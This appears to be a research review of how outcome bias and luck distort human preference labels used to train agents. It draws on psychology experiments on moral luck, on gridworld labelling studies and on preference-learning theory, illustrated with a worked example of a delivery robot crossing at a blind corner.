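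This study isolates chance less well than a shot off the post does. Expected goals can miss some of what makes a team good or bad, and a club may know about problems in the dressing room that neither measure captures. A club might also dismiss an unlucky manager to calm its supporters, without believing the manager was at fault. The study's advantage is that the stakes for both manager and club are about as high as they get in the sport.

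The dismissals also help to explain why experience might not remove outcome bias. Erasmus School of Economics' *Irrational managerial changes remain the norm in Europe’s top football leagues* attributes the improvement that follows a dismissal to chance. A team that has been unlucky for several weeks will probably get better results once its luck returns to normal, whoever is in charge. The club may then conclude that it was right to dismiss the old manager. Hong and Henrich's *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026) found in experiments that people generally attribute too much of both success and failure to skill and effort. A club that makes this mistake about both managers will see the dismissal as a success.

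## Whether seeing two cases side by side weakens the effect

A labeler compares two segments, but most studies of outcome bias ask people to rate one decision at a time. Comparing could weaken the effect by making it obvious that two agents did the same thing, or strengthen it by drawing attention to which got the better result.

Baron and Hershey's first experiment provides some early evidence, because every student rated both versions of each story. Twenty students rated seven matched stories, giving 140 pairs of ratings. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. When the two ratings differed, the successful version was rated higher about five times out of six.

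Not every tie means that the student thought luck was irrelevant, since many students had repeated an earlier answer from memory. The seven-point scale also left little room to express a slight preference. In the next two experiments, which used a scale from −30 to 30, ties fell to 34.8% of 244 pairs of medical decisions and 28.1% of 160 pairs of risky gambles. The stories also differed, so the finer scale may explain only part of the drop.

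### Why effect sizes from the two designs don't match

Someone who rates both versions of a story can try to be consistent, which tends to shrink the gap between the two ratings.

Researchers also have two ways to express a gap in standard deviations. Suppose people's ratings of a decision have a standard deviation of 2 points, because some people approve of surgery much more than others. On average, people rate the successful version about half a point higher than the failed one, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across people. The effect is 0.25 standard deviations if we divide by the variation in ratings, but 1.0 if we divide by the variation in gaps. Researchers can calculate the second figure only if each person rates both versions.

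The replication of the bypass story, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reports effects of 0.21 to 0.53 for the original and 0.77 to 1.10 for its own participants, who each read one version. The replication also used different people and asked them extra questions first, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from judging cases separately. A fair test has to give similar people the same story and vary only whether they see one outcome or both.

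### Two people who do the same thing

Psychologists have run such tests on moral judgments, after finding that outcomes matter when people judge a single case. Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008), in *No harm, no foul*, report six studies in which people condemned ethically questionable behaviour more when it happened to turn out badly. People did so even when chance determined the outcome, and even when they had found the behaviour acceptable before learning the result. However, thinking analytically could override the effect. A later result from the same line of research is less secure, because *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm it in its main preregistered analysis.

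Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, examined what happens when people see both outcomes of a story. A mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves for five minutes. In one version, the mother is called Anna and returns to find her son drowned. In the other, she is called Beth and finds her son still standing by the tub.

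One group of 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. Another group of 95 read about both and rated each woman separately. The table shows the gap between Anna's and Beth's ratings, in standard deviations, and the share of the second group who gave both women the same rating.

| Judgment | Gap when people read one case | Gap when people read both | Same rating for both women |
|---|---|---|---|
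| How wrong it was to leave | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Whether leaving was permissible | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Among people who read both cases, the gap for wrongness would be about 0.29 instead of 0.16 if we divided by the standard deviation of individual people's gaps. The last column, which doesn't depend on the choice of standard deviation, shows that most people treated the two women alike on every judgment, though the majority was much smaller for punishment.

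Kneer and Machery found a similar result with a story about a toymaker who doesn't test a new paint for lead. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint turns out to be safe. Of 320 people who read both, 89% rated the two toymakers' actions equally wrong and 83% rated the men equally blameworthy, but only 55% gave them equal punishment.

Another 89 people read about both mothers and said whether they agreed with statements such as "Anna is just as blameworthy as Beth for leaving her son". For wrongness and blame, 87% agreed that the mothers were equal, compared with 52% for punishment. This test is the closest of these to a labeler's task, because people gave a single answer about the pair.

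### Whether the smaller gap shows a bias

Kneer and Machery conclude that people who judge a single case make an error they would reject on reflection. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) develop this argument in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. They reason that people who thought outcomes should affect blame would still blame the unlucky person more when the outcome was the only difference they could see between two cases, so an effect that mostly disappears in that comparison is probably a mistake.

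In their own story, a farm owner spends money meant for flood protection on new kitchens for the workers' lodgings. Either no flood comes, or a flood kills a worker and two children. The gap in blame between the two outcomes was 0.70 standard deviations among the 169 people who read one version and 0.49 among the 84 who read both. For punishment, the gap was 1.18 in the first group and 0.63 in the second. More than 60% of those who read both versions blamed the two owners equally, but only 49% gave them equal punishment.

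In another story, a driver speeds through a usually empty intersection and either hits a car or doesn't. Of the people who read both versions, 86% blamed the driver equally in each. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories, they found that reading both versions reduced the gaps in blame and punishment, and both reductions were statistically significant.

The results leave some doubt about what people believed. Someone who rates two nearly identical cases in a row may guess that the researchers are testing their consistency. Kneer and Machery also always showed the unlucky case first in side-by-side comparisons. A person who had just condemned Anna for leaving her son might find it awkward to excuse Beth, whereas someone who had first excused Beth might find it easier to condemn Anna. In a further experiment, 140 people read about one toymaker and imagined both endings. Most again gave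 the two endings the same ratings for blame and wrongness. Using one toymaker meant that people could not suspect a difference between two, but they may still have wanted to look consistent.

Kneer and Skoczeń think the gap that remains for punishment reflects what people mean by deserved punishment, which may serve purposes such as deterrence, so they don't count it as a bias in itself. But they accept that some biases might survive a side-by-side comparison, so the remaining gap could be partly bias.

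It is also unclear which effect the comparison removes. Kneer and Machery's story about the mothers gave no odds. In a separate experiment, 566 people each read one version. Those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, and those who read about the safe return put it at 47%. The drowning group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have known the risk was high. This inflated estimate of the risk, known as hindsight bias, seemed to explain much of the outcome's effect on how wrong people thought it was to leave. Nobes et al. (2023) likewise point to negligence as a factor that most research on intentions and outcomes has left out.

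Seeing Anna and Beth together makes it hard to believe that one of them took a much bigger risk. But it may not remove the direct effect that Baron and Hershey looked for, in which people know the odds and still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. The side-by-side stories didn't state the odds. When Baron and Hershey stated them, students still rated the decision higher when it succeeded in 44.3% of pairs, even though they rated both versions, but not side by side.

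### When the better choice has the worse result

In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that evaluating two cases together can increase the weight people give to outcomes, although they had expected it to do the opposite. They described one person with fair intentions whose actions led to a bad outcome, and another with selfish intentions whose actions led to a good one. Participants evaluated either one of these people or both together.

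People who evaluated one person at a time paid more attention to intentions, both when they gave rewards and punishments and when they judged how valuable it would be to deal with that person again. In another experiment, people recommended how to divide funds among investment managers, and outcomes swayed them less when they evaluated the managers separately.

Francesca Gino, who co-wrote this paper, was accused in 2023 of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. Gino's three co-authors on this paper say Gino did not collect data for any of its experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report who handled the data for their joint work. Zhang adds that only Sezer and Zhang had access to the surveys and data files. This removes one reason to distrust the finding, but an independent replication would be better evidence.

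Sezer and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict Kneer and Machery's, because the two sets of stories differ. Anna and Beth did the same thing for the same reason, so a reader comparing them can see that only the outcome differs and ask whether it should matter. The fair person and the selfish person differ in intention as well as outcome. A reader who prefers the selfish person can point to the better result, which is a real advantage, without noticing how much weight they have given it. Sezer and colleagues' last experiment suggests that comparing two people made it harder to attend to their intentions.

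*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* gives another example where comparison helps by exposing a difference that people don't think should matter. Its experiments tested whether people judge harm differently when a powerful person causes it through someone else rather than directly. People did so under conditions that favoured intuition, but not under conditions that favoured reflection.

### Which pairs of segments show that luck was involved

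The two vehicles that enter the same tunnel from the same square are like Anna and Beth. If the clips start together and end at the exits, the labeler sees the same action lead to two different places. This shows the exit doesn't depend on the choice to enter, unless the vehicles differ in some hidden way. The evidence on mothers and toymakers suggests that most labelers judging the decision would then call it a tie.

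The signal is weaker if the clips continue after the exits. The vehicles are then on different squares and have to do different things, so a labeler may credit the lucky one for a neat drive to the marker. The signal is clearest when the chance event comes at the end of the clips.

Most pairs give no such signal. Suppose one vehicle stays on the road and the other enters the tunnel and comes out beside the marker. The vehicles differ in both action and luck, like the people in Sezer and colleagues' experiments. The labeler sees that the tunnel led somewhere better, but the screen doesn't show that two of the three exits are worse or that one of them has a sheep. A labeler judging decisions would also be wrong to call this pair a tie, because entering the tunnel loses 6 points on average.

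Pairs of cases with identical choices are rare unless someone arranges them. If two vehicles start on the same square and each picks one of four directions at random at every step, they will choose the same three actions in one pair out of 64 on average. A trained agent repeats itself more often, but a robot in a real kitchen is hardly ever in exactly the same situation twice. In a simulator, a designer can produce such a pair by restarting from the same state, repeating the actions and letting the random events differ.

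A labeler who has seen one of these pairs might remember that the tunnel is random and discount luck when later comparing it with the road. That would extend the benefit to many more pairs, but knowing that chance was involved isn't always enough. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, employers saw exactly how much effort workers made and knew that a die decided the rest, yet they still fined workers more after an unlucky roll. Fines are a form of punishment, and in the moral experiments, too, outcomes affected judgments about punishment the most. So a labeler who thinks of a click as a reward for the agent may give luck more weight than one who thinks of it as an assessment of a choice.

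### What a "no preference" option changes

A labeler who must pick the better of two segments can't correctly label two identical choices. Asking which segment is better also implies that one of them is, whereas Kneer and Machery asked people whether they agreed that the two mothers were equal. Up to 87% agreed, but that figure may overstate how many labelers would ignore the outcome.

The 1988 ratings can illustrate how much the treatment of ties matters. The table is for hypothetical labelers who compare pairs of segments with identical choices but different luck, and who lean the way Baron and Hershey's students did. It shows the lucky segment's share of the votes and the score lead that corresponds to that share under the logistic formula. The lead should be zero if the score measures only decisions.

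| Treatment of the 46.4% who see no difference | Votes for the lucky segment | Lead in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Half a vote for each segment | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Discarded | 82.7% | 1.56 |
| Forced to choose, and all pick the better result | 90.7% | 2.28 |

The students' opinions are the same in every row, but the inferred reward for luck is three times as large in the last row as in the first. If labelers who judged the segments equal picked at random when forced to choose, the inferred reward would match the first row on average. But the outcome is the only visible difference between the segments, so labelers may use it to break the tie.

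The wording of the buttons also matters, because Christiano and colleagues' algorithm counted ties but discarded "can't tell" answers. A labeler who isn't sure whether luck should count might press either the tie button or "can't tell". If most of these labelers press "can't tell", the algorithm learns mainly from people who had a preference, as in the second row.

A "no preference" option doesn't solve the problem when the choices differ. A labeler may half suspect that the vehicle in the tunnel was lucky but still be impressed by where it came out, and so judge the two drives about equally good. The algorithm would count half a vote for each, although a labeler who judged by regret would pick the vehicle on the road more than 99% of the time.

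## Whether people labelling agent segments reward luck

Knox and colleagues asked people to compare segments from a driving game and found that regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. This result doesn't show whether labelers ignore luck, because nothing in the game happened by chance. The change in expected return was therefore always the regret with its sign reversed, so people who cared only about choices would have given the same answers as people who cared about how much better or worse off each vehicle ended up.

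### Labels from a game without chance

The game was an earlier version of the one with tunnels. A van drove around a 10 by 10 grid, and ordinary moves, the destination and the sheep were worth the same points as in the tunnel version. Moves on brick took away 2 points, coins added one and roadblocks subtracted one. People recruited online learned the rules by driving the van, with the points described as dollars. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, most of them three moves long. For each pair, they could choose one segment or answer "same" or "can't tell".

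Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 participants who did poorly on questions about the rules, and another 35 who had preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

They compared the preference models by average penalty (lower is better). The last column of the table converts each penalty back into a typical probability.

| Score in the logistic formula | Average penalty | Typical probability of the actual answer |
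|---|---|---|
| None (always 50%) | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| First state, rewards and last state, each with its own weight | 0.548 | 57.8% |

Regret explained the labels better than partial return did, but it still left a lot unexplained. Some of that was unavoidable, because no formula can do better than 50% on a pair that the labeler judged equal.

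The last row shows how people departed from regret. In a game without chance, regret gives equal weight to the rewards, the last state's value and the first state's value, which is subtracted. When Knox and colleagues let the weights vary, the last state's value had a weight of 0.94, compared with 1 for the rewards, but the first state's value had a weight of only 0.53.

People therefore seem to have given vehicles some credit for starting in a good place. Suppose two vans each drive three squares along the best route, but one starts ten squares closer to the destination. Both have zero regret. Before rescaling, the fitted weights were 0.32 for the last state and −0.18 for the first, which gives the closer van a lead of (0.32 − 0.18) × 10 = 1.4. Under the logistic formula, that lead means an 80% chance that a labeler picks the closer van.

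This is a kind of luck, since the researchers chose where each van started. But people may simply have found it hard to work out how much a van could have earned from its first square. The result also doesn't show how people treat chance events that follow a choice, such as the exit from a tunnel.

### The tunnel experiment

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added the tunnels, which had random exits. Entering either of the two leftmost tunnels was the best move available, because they were far from the marker and most exits would bring the vehicle closer. Entering either of the two rightmost tunnels was a mistake, because the vehicle was already close to the marker.

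Three groups of ten people labelled the same pairs of segments, about 50 pairs per person. The first group answered the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The second answered the question written for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The third answered the question written for the change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

In the neutral group, which was not pushed in either direction, picking the segment with the larger change in expected return predicted 67.8% of answers, and picking the one with less regret predicted 65.9%. The group gave at most 500 answers, so the gap is ten answers or fewer, which is far too small to show whether people were rewarding luck.

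Neither of the other questions clearly had its intended effect. Answers to the decision-making question fitted the logistic formula for regret slightly better than the neutral group's did, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Picking the segment with less regret predicted only 61.2% of these answers, worse than for the neutral group. For the question about where to start, the change in expected return predicted 69.4% of the answers, slightly more than for the neutral group, but again not significantly (p = 0.88 for the logistic formula).

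Only one result was significant, and it was unexpected. Answers to the question about where to start fitted regret better than the neutral group's answers did (p < 0.01 in the detailed analysis, p < 0.05 in the main text). The question was meant to favour results, but it apparently moved people towards judging choices.

The question's wording may explain this. Someone asked which path they would "start with" might imagine choosing before knowing where each path leads, which is how the choice should be judged.

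But this group may just have been more careful. Its answers fitted both formulas better than the other two groups' did. Discussing their other experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reason that if one group had merely understood the game better, its answers would fit every preference model best, and they point out that this didn't happen there. It did happen in the tunnel experiment, so the apparent move towards regret may have little to do with luck.

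They also trained an algorithm on each group's labels. When the algorithm assumed that people judged by the change in expected return, it learned near-optimal driving more often from the labels of the group asked where to start than from those of the neutral group. When it assumed regret, the decision-making question improved results with larger sets of labels but made no difference or worsened them with smaller ones. More careful labelling could also explain the first result, so it isn't good evidence that the question changed what people were judging.

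### What ten people per group can show

Most of the pairs probably couldn't show whether people reward luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the procedure from an earlier experiment without tunnels, where they made most segments by choosing three actions at random. If about 4% of squares are tunnels, a vehicle moving at random enters one in roughly one segment out of eight. On that estimate, no more than about a quarter of the pairs included a tunnel trip. In the others, the luck terms are zero and the two scores rank the segments identically.

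Ten people per group is also very few. If the rate at which people side with the luckier vehicle varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for ten people has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 9. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of 25 points between two questions but would often miss a smaller one.

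The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat every label as independent, even though each person supplied about 50. One unusually careful person could improve the fit on a tenth of a group's labels.

The published results combine all the pairs, so they don't show how people answered when two vehicles made the same choices and only their exits differed. Even with only ten people, those answers could be informative. If all ten usually favoured the luckier vehicle, that would be good evidence that most people do, because it would happen only about once in 1,000 experiments if people were equally likely to lean either way.

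The same paper's experiments with training and with scores shown on screen had clearer effects, but they used games without chance.

### Judging machines by their results

Other studies have looked at how people judge machines, or people who rely on machines, after good and bad results. They suggest that involving a machine doesn't by itself stop people from judging by outcomes.

In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant made a risky investment on behalf of another, either choosing it personally or leaving the choice to an algorithm. The second participant, whose money was at stake, then rewarded or penalised the first. The result of the investment significantly affected the rewards and penalties, whether or not an algorithm had made the choice.

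Unlike the studies of the bypass story, this design includes people who set the reward before they know the result. Ismagilova (2023) explains this feature for an earlier version of the design in *Human technology interaction*. Researchers can compare these people's rewards with those given after a success and after a failure to find out whether good luck raises rewards, bad luck lowers them, or both.

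*Artificial fairness?* found a similar effect for police decisions. About 640 people judged decisions that relied on either an algorithm or a human, and rated the successful ones less biased. The reported test statistic implies a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations. (The printed averages imply one ten times as large, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.) The researchers found no sign that the gap depended on whether an algorithm was involved. This may not be outcome bias, though, because someone who doesn't know how reliable a police algorithm is can reasonably learn something from its success.

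Outcomes may affect blame differently. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people were less willing to blame an artificial agent when its action had a bad outcome than when it had a neutral one, the opposite of the usual effect. They suggest that people are wary of blaming a robot for harm because this could let the responsible human escape blame. The same reversal seems unlikely when a labeler compares two clips of a simulated van, because there is no such human to worry about.

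*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) also found a difference only after bad outcomes. Its participants judged people who had delegated a decision to a human or a machine. When the decision turned out badly, they were more lenient towards people who had delegated it to a machine. Labelers might also react differently to good and bad luck.

These studies are only indirect evidence about labels. In the investment and delegation experiments, people judged a human who had relied on a machine, not the machine's own choices. People also use rewards and blame for purposes that a label needn't serve, such as discouraging careless delegation.

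*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines a different problem, that people may learn the wrong lesson from a result. Twenty-six people played six rounds of a naval strategy game with advice from two AI agents, one for defence and one for attack. Scores tended to be higher when players sent out defensive aircraft late and gradually. But after a bad round, players often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack instead.

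A bad score could result from bad play or from the difficulty level the researchers had set, so this isn't a test of luck. It does suggest that a labeler who sees a long segment end badly may blame the wrong action. The risk is probably smaller with three-move segments, where there are few actions to blame.

### How to measure the weight of luck

A more direct test would show people two segments with the same starting state and the same actions but different outcomes due to chance. The segments have equal regret, so any preference between them would depend on λ, the weight a labeller gives to luck.

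The calculation also needs a number for how consistently people choose, because some labelers click more carefully than others. Call it β. If D is the difference between the two segments' luck terms, the probability that a labeler picks the luckier one is:

P(luckier) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × λ × D))

These pairs alone reveal only β multiplied by λ. A careful labeler who gives luck a small weight could produce the same answers as a careless one who gives it a large weight. To separate the two numbers, researchers would also need pairs in which nothing happens by chance but one vehicle drives worse. If R is the difference in regret, then:

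P(less regret) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × R))

Suppose a tunnel has three equally likely exits, which are 5, 15 and 25 moves from the marker. The average is 15 moves, so the luck term is +10 for the nearest exit, 0 for the middle one and −10 for the farthest. Labelers compare a vehicle that came out of the nearest exit with one that came out of the middle exit, and 70% pick the first. The luck terms differ by 10, and the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 30 is 0.85, so β × λ = 0.85 ÷ 10 = 0.085.

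In the pairs without chance, one vehicle drives straight towards the marker while the other takes two steps in the wrong direction. Each wrong step wastes two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, so R is 4. If 80% of labelers pick the better driver, β is the logarithm of 80 ÷ 20 divided by 4, or 0.35. Then:

λ = 0.085 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.24

A point of luck would therefore count about a quarter as much as a point of regret. A researcher who skipped the second kind of pair and assumed β was 1 would get 0.085, about a third of the correct value.

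If 400 people each labelled one pair of each kind, λ would be between about 0.17 and 0.33, given the margin of error. That would be enough to conclude that labellers, at least on average, neither ignore luck nor judge entirely by results.

Comparing the middle exit with the furthest one would give a separate estimate for bad luck. Baron and Hershey's students sometimes reacted more strongly to bad luck than to good luck. Asking different groups the three questions from the tunnel experiment would show whether the wording changes λ.

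The difference in luck between the two segments shouldn't be too large. In the original example, hitting a sheep makes a difference of 99 points, and with the numbers above, more than 99.9% of labelers would pick the vehicle that avoided it. If λ were half as large, over 98% still would. Such a pair could show that people reward luck, but it would be poor for measuring how much.

Researchers would also have to rule out reasonable explanations for preferring the lucky vehicle. They could tell labelers the odds of each exit, check that labelers remember those odds, and explain that the same program drove both vehicles. The clips should stop at the exits so that later driving doesn't affect the answers. *Lessons from Luck* tested language models with a similar design.

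Many labelers would probably see no difference between the two vehicles. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, people read a story about harm to plants and considered a lucky and an unlucky person together. More than 80% agreed to some extent that the two deserved the same judgment for wrongness, blame and punishment. The lucky vehicle could therefore get 70% of the vote if 45% of labelers picked it, 5% picked the unlucky one and 50% chose a tie, counted as half a vote for each vehicle. The average λ would then describe hardly anyone, so each person should label several pairs to show who ignores luck.

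The usual check for careless labelers would also need to change. Like Knox and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred a segment ending in a sheep to one that didn't. That makes sense when a vehicle drives into the sheep by choice. But if a random tunnel exit put it there, someone who ignores luck and is forced to choose between two identical decisions might pick the unlucky vehicle half the time. The check would then remove many of the people whose λ is zero, and the remaining labelers would seem to care more about luck than people generally do.

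## When outcome-driven labels teach an agent the wrong behaviour

As the tunnel example showed, collecting more labels doesn't remove the effect of luck, and an action can win most of its comparisons even when it's the worse choice. The labelling error can be much more serious when bad outcomes are rare but disastrous.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can cross a road at a blind corner or wait for the traffic lights. Crossing at the corner gains 1 point 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the robot loses 100 points because a car hits it. Crossing therefore scores an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 points. Waiting scores 0, so the robot should wait.

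Labelers compare clips of crossing with clips of waiting. If they always pick the better result, crossing wins 95% of the pairs. If the algorithm gives each action a single score, the logistic formula puts crossing ahead by ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94 points, when it is really 4.05 points worse than waiting. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

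The error is smaller, but still there, when labelers sometimes make mistakes. If their choices follow the logistic formula, they prefer a successful crossing to waiting 73% of the time and almost never prefer a crash, so crossing wins 0.95 × 73% = 69% of the pairs.

| How labelers choose | Share of pairs that crossing wins | Inferred lead for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better result | 95% | 2.94 |
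| Logistic formula applied to results | 69% | 0.82 |
| Logistic formula applied to regret | 1.7% | −4.05 |

This happens only if labelers judge almost entirely by results. If λ is the weight a labeler gives to luck, a successful crossing scores −4.05 + 5.05λ, which is above zero only if λ is more than 0.80. A labeler who gave luck half its full weight would still prefer waiting to a successful crossing.

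However, that labeler would have to know about the 5% risk. Someone who has watched 20 crossings has a 36% chance of having seen no crash, and may believe crossing at the corner is a good decision. Their labels would mislead the algorithm even if they had no outcome bias.

Counting wins often gives the right answer. The lottery ticket described earlier loses 99 comparisons out of 100 with keeping the money, and it is a bad buy. If the robot lost 10 points in a crash instead of 100, crossing would average +0.45 and would be the better choice. Counting fails when a rare result is large enough to outweigh all the common ones. It then overrates actions with rare disasters and underrates actions with rare jackpots.

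The share of wins also depends on which clips people see. If a researcher finds crashes interesting and adds more of them until they make up half of the crossing clips, the two actions tie. Marklund and Van Roy make a similar point about algorithms that assume partial return. If a dataset often pairs a poor action with a promising final state, these algorithms can rank that action above a better one, even when labelers judge the final states correctly.

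### Votes and averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result about what it calls hidden context, which is information that affects people's answers but that the algorithm doesn't receive. In its main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content. They outvote the students to whom the grants matter a great deal, so the chatbot learns to mention grants less.

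If the algorithm scores only actions, luck is hidden context, because labelers see the car hit the robot but the algorithm's input includes only the fact that the robot crossed. Like the low-income students, the crashes are a minority with a lot at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average worth in some cases, such as when luck is independent and has the same bell-shaped distribution for every option. So luck would cancel out if it affected every route in the same way, but it doesn't when only one route carries a rare disaster. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the correct ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels. Numerical ratings don't have this problem. If people rated every successful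 crossing 1 and every crash −100, the average rating would approach −4.05.

Their simulation shows the opposite error, in which labels undervalue a gamble. Each option had a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth exactly their number, while the rest were equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing. An option worth 1.8 or nothing averages 0.9, but it has the same Borda count as an option always worth 0.4. The standard method learned scores that closely followed the Borda counts.

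Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) later examined, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, how much average benefit can be lost this way when people follow the logistic formula but value things differently. They compare the best achievable average benefit with what each training method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, every method falls short in some cases, however many people take part. The same mathematics applies to luck if possible outcomes take the place of different people.

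The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens out for large differences. A crash that loses 100 points can take away at most one vote, the same as a crash that loses 10. Votes would average correctly if the chance of picking an option rose in a straight line with its advantage, for example from 0% for an option 100 points worse to 100% for one 100 points better. A successful crossing would then beat waiting 50.5% of the time and a crash never would, so crossing would win 48% of the pairs and the labels would correctly favour waiting. But people who can see that a successful crossing is slightly better will probably pick it much more often than 50.5% of the time.

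*Sign-SZPO* (2025) tests an algorithm that doesn't need to know which curve labelers follow. Its simulated labelers used either the logistic curve or a straight line to compare runs in a grid world where an agent's moves could go astray at random. The algorithm worked with both, but it collected 1,000 runs between updates to deal with the noise. A single stray move is probably a milder kind of luck than a rare crash, so this is only weak evidence that the method would keep the robot off the road.

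The measure used by Gölz and colleagues can also make a dangerous mistake look small, because it is a ratio of average benefits. On a scale where a crash is 0 and a successful crossing is 1, waiting scores 0.99. A robot that always crosses averages 0.95, because a car hits it once in every 20 crossings. The ratio is 1.04, so the robot appears to lose only 4% of the available benefit.

They recommend an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. It has the best worst-case guarantee of the methods they study. But with only two options, it picks whichever wins more often, so the robot would still cross.

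*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what fitting the logistic formula recovers when its assumptions fail. Under a certain independence condition, the result is the logarithm of the ratio of an option's frequency among chosen items to its frequency among rejected ones. This also measures how often an option wins but not by how much.

### Learning how bad a crash is

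Another kind of algorithm scores the state that an action leads to. From the same labels, it can learn that getting across safely is better than waiting and that waiting is better than a crash. The agent then learns from experience how often crossing ends in a crash, and can weigh the two outcomes of crossing by their true odds.

Outcome-driven labels can, in principle, teach an agent good behaviour. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an algorithm can, with high probability, find a near-optimal policy from comparisons between whole runs if the labels follow the logistic formula applied to outcome rewards.

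But as with the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one, the algorithm has to learn how bad the crash is, not just that it is bad. If a safe crossing scores 1 and waiting scores 0, the robot will wait only if the crash scores below −19, because 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. Labels seldom show whether a score is that low, because even if the crash scored exactly −19, a labeler following the formula would prefer it to waiting only about once in 180 million comparisons.

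Suppose the penalty for a crash were only 5 points. Crossing would then average +0.70 and would be the better choice. About 50 of 1,000 comparisons would show a crash, and there is a 71% chance that labellers would reject the crash in all 50. They would also reject it in all 50 if the penalty were 100 points, so the two sets of labels would look the same, even though the robot should cross under the smaller penalty and wait under the larger one.

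When a crash loses every comparison, lowering its score always improves the fit a little, so the best-fitting score is minus infinity. In practice, the score depends on when training stops and how strongly the algorithm discourages extreme values, neither of which reflects how bad a crash is. The resulting robot could cross recklessly or refuse even tiny risks that are worth taking.

Careless labels can also make the crash seem much less bad than it is. If labelers answer at random 10% of the time, the crash wins about 5% of its comparisons with waiting. An algorithm that doesn't allow for carelessness would give the crash a score of −2.94 and a safe crossing a score of 0.89. Crossing would then average about +0.69, so the robot would cross. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm did allow for 10% random answers, which prevents this mistake. But scores of −10 and −100 still predict almost exactly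 the same labels, so the algorithm can't tell them apart.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes another problem with inferring the size of a difference from how often people choose each option. Datasets for training language models usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, and one comparison can't show whether people would prefer the first response 55% or 99% of the time.

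Scoring states still has an advantage over scoring actions, because a designer can see from the scores that the algorithm has underestimated how bad the crash is, and can correct that score. If the algorithm has learned only that crossing is worth 2.94 points more than waiting, the designer has no separate crash score to correct.

### Learning a policy without a reward function

Some algorithms don't learn a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly from labels, on the assumption that people judge by regret.

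Their method comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to keep its behaviour varied as well as collect reward. In this setting, an action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, equals α × log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability that the optimal policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the importance of variety. Let L(A) be the sum of log π(a|s) over the steps in segment A. Leaving out the discount for later steps, the logistic formula becomes:

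P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(L(A) − L(B)))

Training fits this formula to the labels in the usual way, but adjusts the policy instead of a reward function. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited labels that follow regret.

The proof doesn't cover labels that follow results. If crossing wins 95% of the pairs and α is 1, a lead of 2.94 corresponds to odds of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1, so the robot's fitted policy crosses 95% of the time, in effect copying the share of wins. A smaller α makes it cross even more often. With regret labels and an α of 1, it would cross only 1.7% of the time.

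An algorithm that scores states has a later stage in which the agent experiences crashes and can account for how likely they are. Contrastive preference learning skips that stage and learns the policy directly from the labels, so a mistake in the labels goes straight into the robot's behaviour.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the robot received direct measurements of its surroundings. When the robot worked from images, the method trained about 1.6 times as fast as the main competing method and used less than a quarter as many parameters. But a computer generated the labels from estimated regret, so these tests don't show what happens when labelers judge in some other way.

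Their tests with human labels had mixed results. The tests used four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. The method was clearly best on one set, scoring 109 against 89 for the next best, but on another it scored 48 while the best method scored 77. The researchers suspect that the labels for that set didn't follow regret, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. This is only a guess, but if it is right, a wrong assumption about labelers can make the method perform much worse.

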